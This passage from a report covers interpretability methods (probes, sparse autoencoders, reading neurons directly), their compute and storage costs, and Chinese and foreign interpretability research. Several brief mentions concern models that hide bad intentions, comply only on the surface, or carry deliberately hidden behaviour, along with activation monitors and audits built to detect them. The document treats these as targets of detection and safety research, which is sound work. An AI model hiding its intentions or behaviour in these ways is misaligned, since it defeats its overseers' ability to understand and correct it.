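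A probe can also monitor a model in use. It needs about 10,000 operations per token, while Qwen3-32B needs 64 billion, so even a start-up short of chips could run one on every conversation. The main weakness of probes is that they find only concepts for which researchers already have labelled examples. They may also detect something that accompanies the concept instead, such as the tone in which people tend to write false statements.

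### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into separate features without labels. Researchers developed it because a model seems to represent more concepts than it has numbers in an activation, which is called superposition. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, with $(1, 0)$ for French, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for law and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for computer code. Each concept then has its own direction, but neither number stands for a single concept.

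*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, a study of how such training changes a model's insides, gives the usual formula for the first step, the encoder:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Here $M$ is a table of learned weights, $c$ is the list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A text about law might produce the activation $(-1, 1.73)$. If the rows of $M$ are the three directions and $b$ is zero, multiplying $M$ by the activation gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU leaves only the law feature, with strength 2. The second step, the decoder, multiplies the law direction by 2 and recovers the original activation, $\hat{x} = (-1, 1.73)$.

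A real autoencoder has to learn these directions from a huge number of activations. In the simplest version, the training program minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or have a language model read them, to work out what the feature means.

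### The cost of autoencoders

An autoencoder for one layer is small, but researchers often want one for every layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe a suite of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B version. They note that the high cost of a full suite limits research outside industry. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the suite used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so the suite took about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The 55,000 chip-hours figure comes from this total and assumes H100s running at a third of their top speed.

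The table compares this with estimates for smaller projects, calculated in the same way. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a set of autoencoders trained only on programming text and intended to help speed up the model's output. Llama Scope comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, and its estimate assumes one billion training tokens per autoencoder.

| Project | Model studied | H100 chip-hours |
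|---|---|---|
| One linear probe, 10,000 short texts | Qwen3-32B | 0.3 |
| Autoencoders for 64 layers, 110 million tokens each | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 |
| Llama Scope, 256 autoencoders | Llama 3.1 8B | 900 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, three sizes | 55,000 |

Even Gemma Scope took less than half as many chip-hours as the final RL runs for Olmo 3. A cluster of 760 H100s, about the November rule's threshold, could do Gemma Scope's computing in three days. Researchers can also use less compute by covering fewer layers. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes training one autoencoder per group of similar layers instead of one per layer.

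Interpretability research can also require a lot of storage. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope, enough to fill over 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. A university would struggle to store that much data even if it had plenty of chips. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* also describes networks in the new suite that span several layers, so that researchers can trace a computation through the model.

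These suites still cover models far smaller than the leading ones. Gemma 3 27B has less than 2% as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4, and a full suite for the larger model would cost much more. But one laboratory can pay for a suite and let everyone else use it, as Google DeepMind did.

Google DeepMind has since moved away from this compute-intensive approach for reasons other than a shortage of chips. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), its interpretability team describes turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. The team had already published negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks, and in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* it says it has deprioritized fundamental research on them.

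Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim for a full account of how a model works and now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss bad intentions. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations and investigating why Claude models misbehaved in particular incidents. Developers with few chips who skip autoencoders may be acting on the same evidence as Google.

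### Chinese interpretability research

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that interpretability made up a much smaller share of Chinese research on frontier AI safety than other subjects. Concordia AI attributed this partly to counting only papers on large models or on AI for science, since much interpretability work uses small models. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how much interpretability research Chinese groups did overall. According to a summary titled *new report on the state of ai safety in china*, Concordia AI's first report, in 2023, found that several Chinese laboratories had explored interpretability extensively, mainly for image recognition.

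The 2024 report also describes how researchers at Peking University used a method that needs little compute. They applied linear decoding, the technique behind probes, to the activations of language models and could read off beliefs that the models represented. This suggests that the models have some ability to keep track of what others believe.

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese safety papers in April 2026, up from nearly 15 a month in the 2024 report, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Labenz says on The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability is growing too, and names two papers from March 2026. One examines models that comply on the surface while their internal representations remain indifferent to morality, and the other looks for the parts of a model responsible for its safe behaviour. Two papers are too few to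 show whether interpretability has grown faster than other safety research or only at the same rate.

Most of the 11 leading Chinese safety groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024 were at universities, and a few were in companies and state-backed laboratories. Labenz found much the same in 2026, and noted that China lacks the independent non-profits that do much of this research in the United States. University groups everywhere have far fewer chips than the companies that train leading models, so they would tend to study small models even without export controls.

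Fudan University's suite of autoencoders shows that a Chinese university can do interpretability work that takes more computing power than fitting probes. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders on the layers and sublayers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. They released the autoencoders and the training software, partly so that other researchers would not have to train their own. The suite appeared two months after Gemma Scope. By then, the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for two years.

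Alibaba has done similar work on its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces 14 groups of autoencoders for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Alibaba Cloud presents them as a way to understand the models, control their answers, sort and create training data, and improve training and evaluation. Alibaba has evidently found enough compute for autoencoders while also serving customers. The practical uses suggest that it can justify the expense as product development, whether or not the work helps with safety.

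Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS SAE*, released a set of autoencoders for steering Qwen towards refusing harmful requests. They warn against treating the set as a general safety system, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if its features don't represent what they appear to.

### Interpretability tools on Huawei chips

It is unclear how well the common interpretability tools run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers often use TransformerLens, which loads an open model in a form that exposes its internal steps, or nnsight, which lets them read and change a model's signals as it runs. Both are built on PyTorch, a machine-learning library for which Huawei supplies an Ascend extension. Recording a whole layer's output, which is enough for a probe or a steering vector, should therefore need little adaptation.

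Signals within a layer could be harder to record. Combined kernels, like those the Shenzhen institute used to speed up training, may never store the values computed between their steps. A researcher who wants these values has to use slower, separate kernels or write a version that saves them. Slower kernels matter less in interpretability work than in training, because most experiments are short.

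Training an autoencoder is mostly multiplying large matrices, which suits Ascend chips better than sparse attention does. Some designs keep only the strongest features for each token, and their fast versions may rely on kernels written for Nvidia chips. But autoencoder training doesn't need the two matching engines that online RL does, and a team could record activations on one kind of chip and train the autoencoder on another. If Huawei's software holds back any alignment work, interpretability is unlikely to be the worst affected.

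### Chinese models in foreign laboratories

Because many Chinese models have open weights, research on them doesn't depend on China's supply of chips. Several American studies from late 2026 used Qwen models, and the Fudan group had earlier used one of Meta's. Visitors to the website Neuronpedia can browse features from Qwen Scope without any AI chips.

Foreign research can't fully replace a developer's own. Outsiders usually receive only the finished model, while the developer can examine versions saved during training, see which data caused a problem and fix it before release. Moonshot or DeepSeek would also have to read the foreign research and act on it. When a developer is short of chips, open weights therefore do more to help the public understand its model than to make the model safer.

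### Reading neurons directly

A neuron in a language model is a unit that combines its inputs into a single number. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of them. Neurons are part of the model, so a researcher who can interpret them directly doesn't need to train an autoencoder. Anthropic (2023) explained that researchers had largely given up on this approach because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

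Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American interpretability company, helped to find some of the best-known evidence for that view and now thinks researchers misread it. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Goodfire found similar results in Kimi K3.

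Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection would hold even if Cammarata were right about neurons, because researchers could know what each neuron does and still not know how millions of them produce a decision.

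More systematic studies support part of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons described a model's computations as compactly as autoencoder features did. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so this doesn't show that the descriptions capture fine distinctions.

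In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the same name, John, in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

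*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested the use of neurons for safety tasks without further training. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and examining neurons helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with few chips and some labelled data would therefore often detect harmful text better with a probe, which needs almost no compute.

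Larger models may be harder to interpret through their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats Goodfire's test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so researchers have far more to explain.

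Researchers who skip the autoencoder still have to pay for descriptions of what each neuron does. If an AI agent read 50,000 tokens and wrote 5,000 for each neuron in Qwen3-32B, describing all 1.6 million would cost about $170,000 at DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro. The computing for Gemma Scope, a suite of autoencoders, would cost about $110,000 at $2 per chip-hour. But autoencoder features need descriptions too, and a full suite usually has more features than the model has neurons, so describing neurons still saves money. A researcher investigating one incident can save much more by describing only the few hundred neurons that were active when the model misbehaved.
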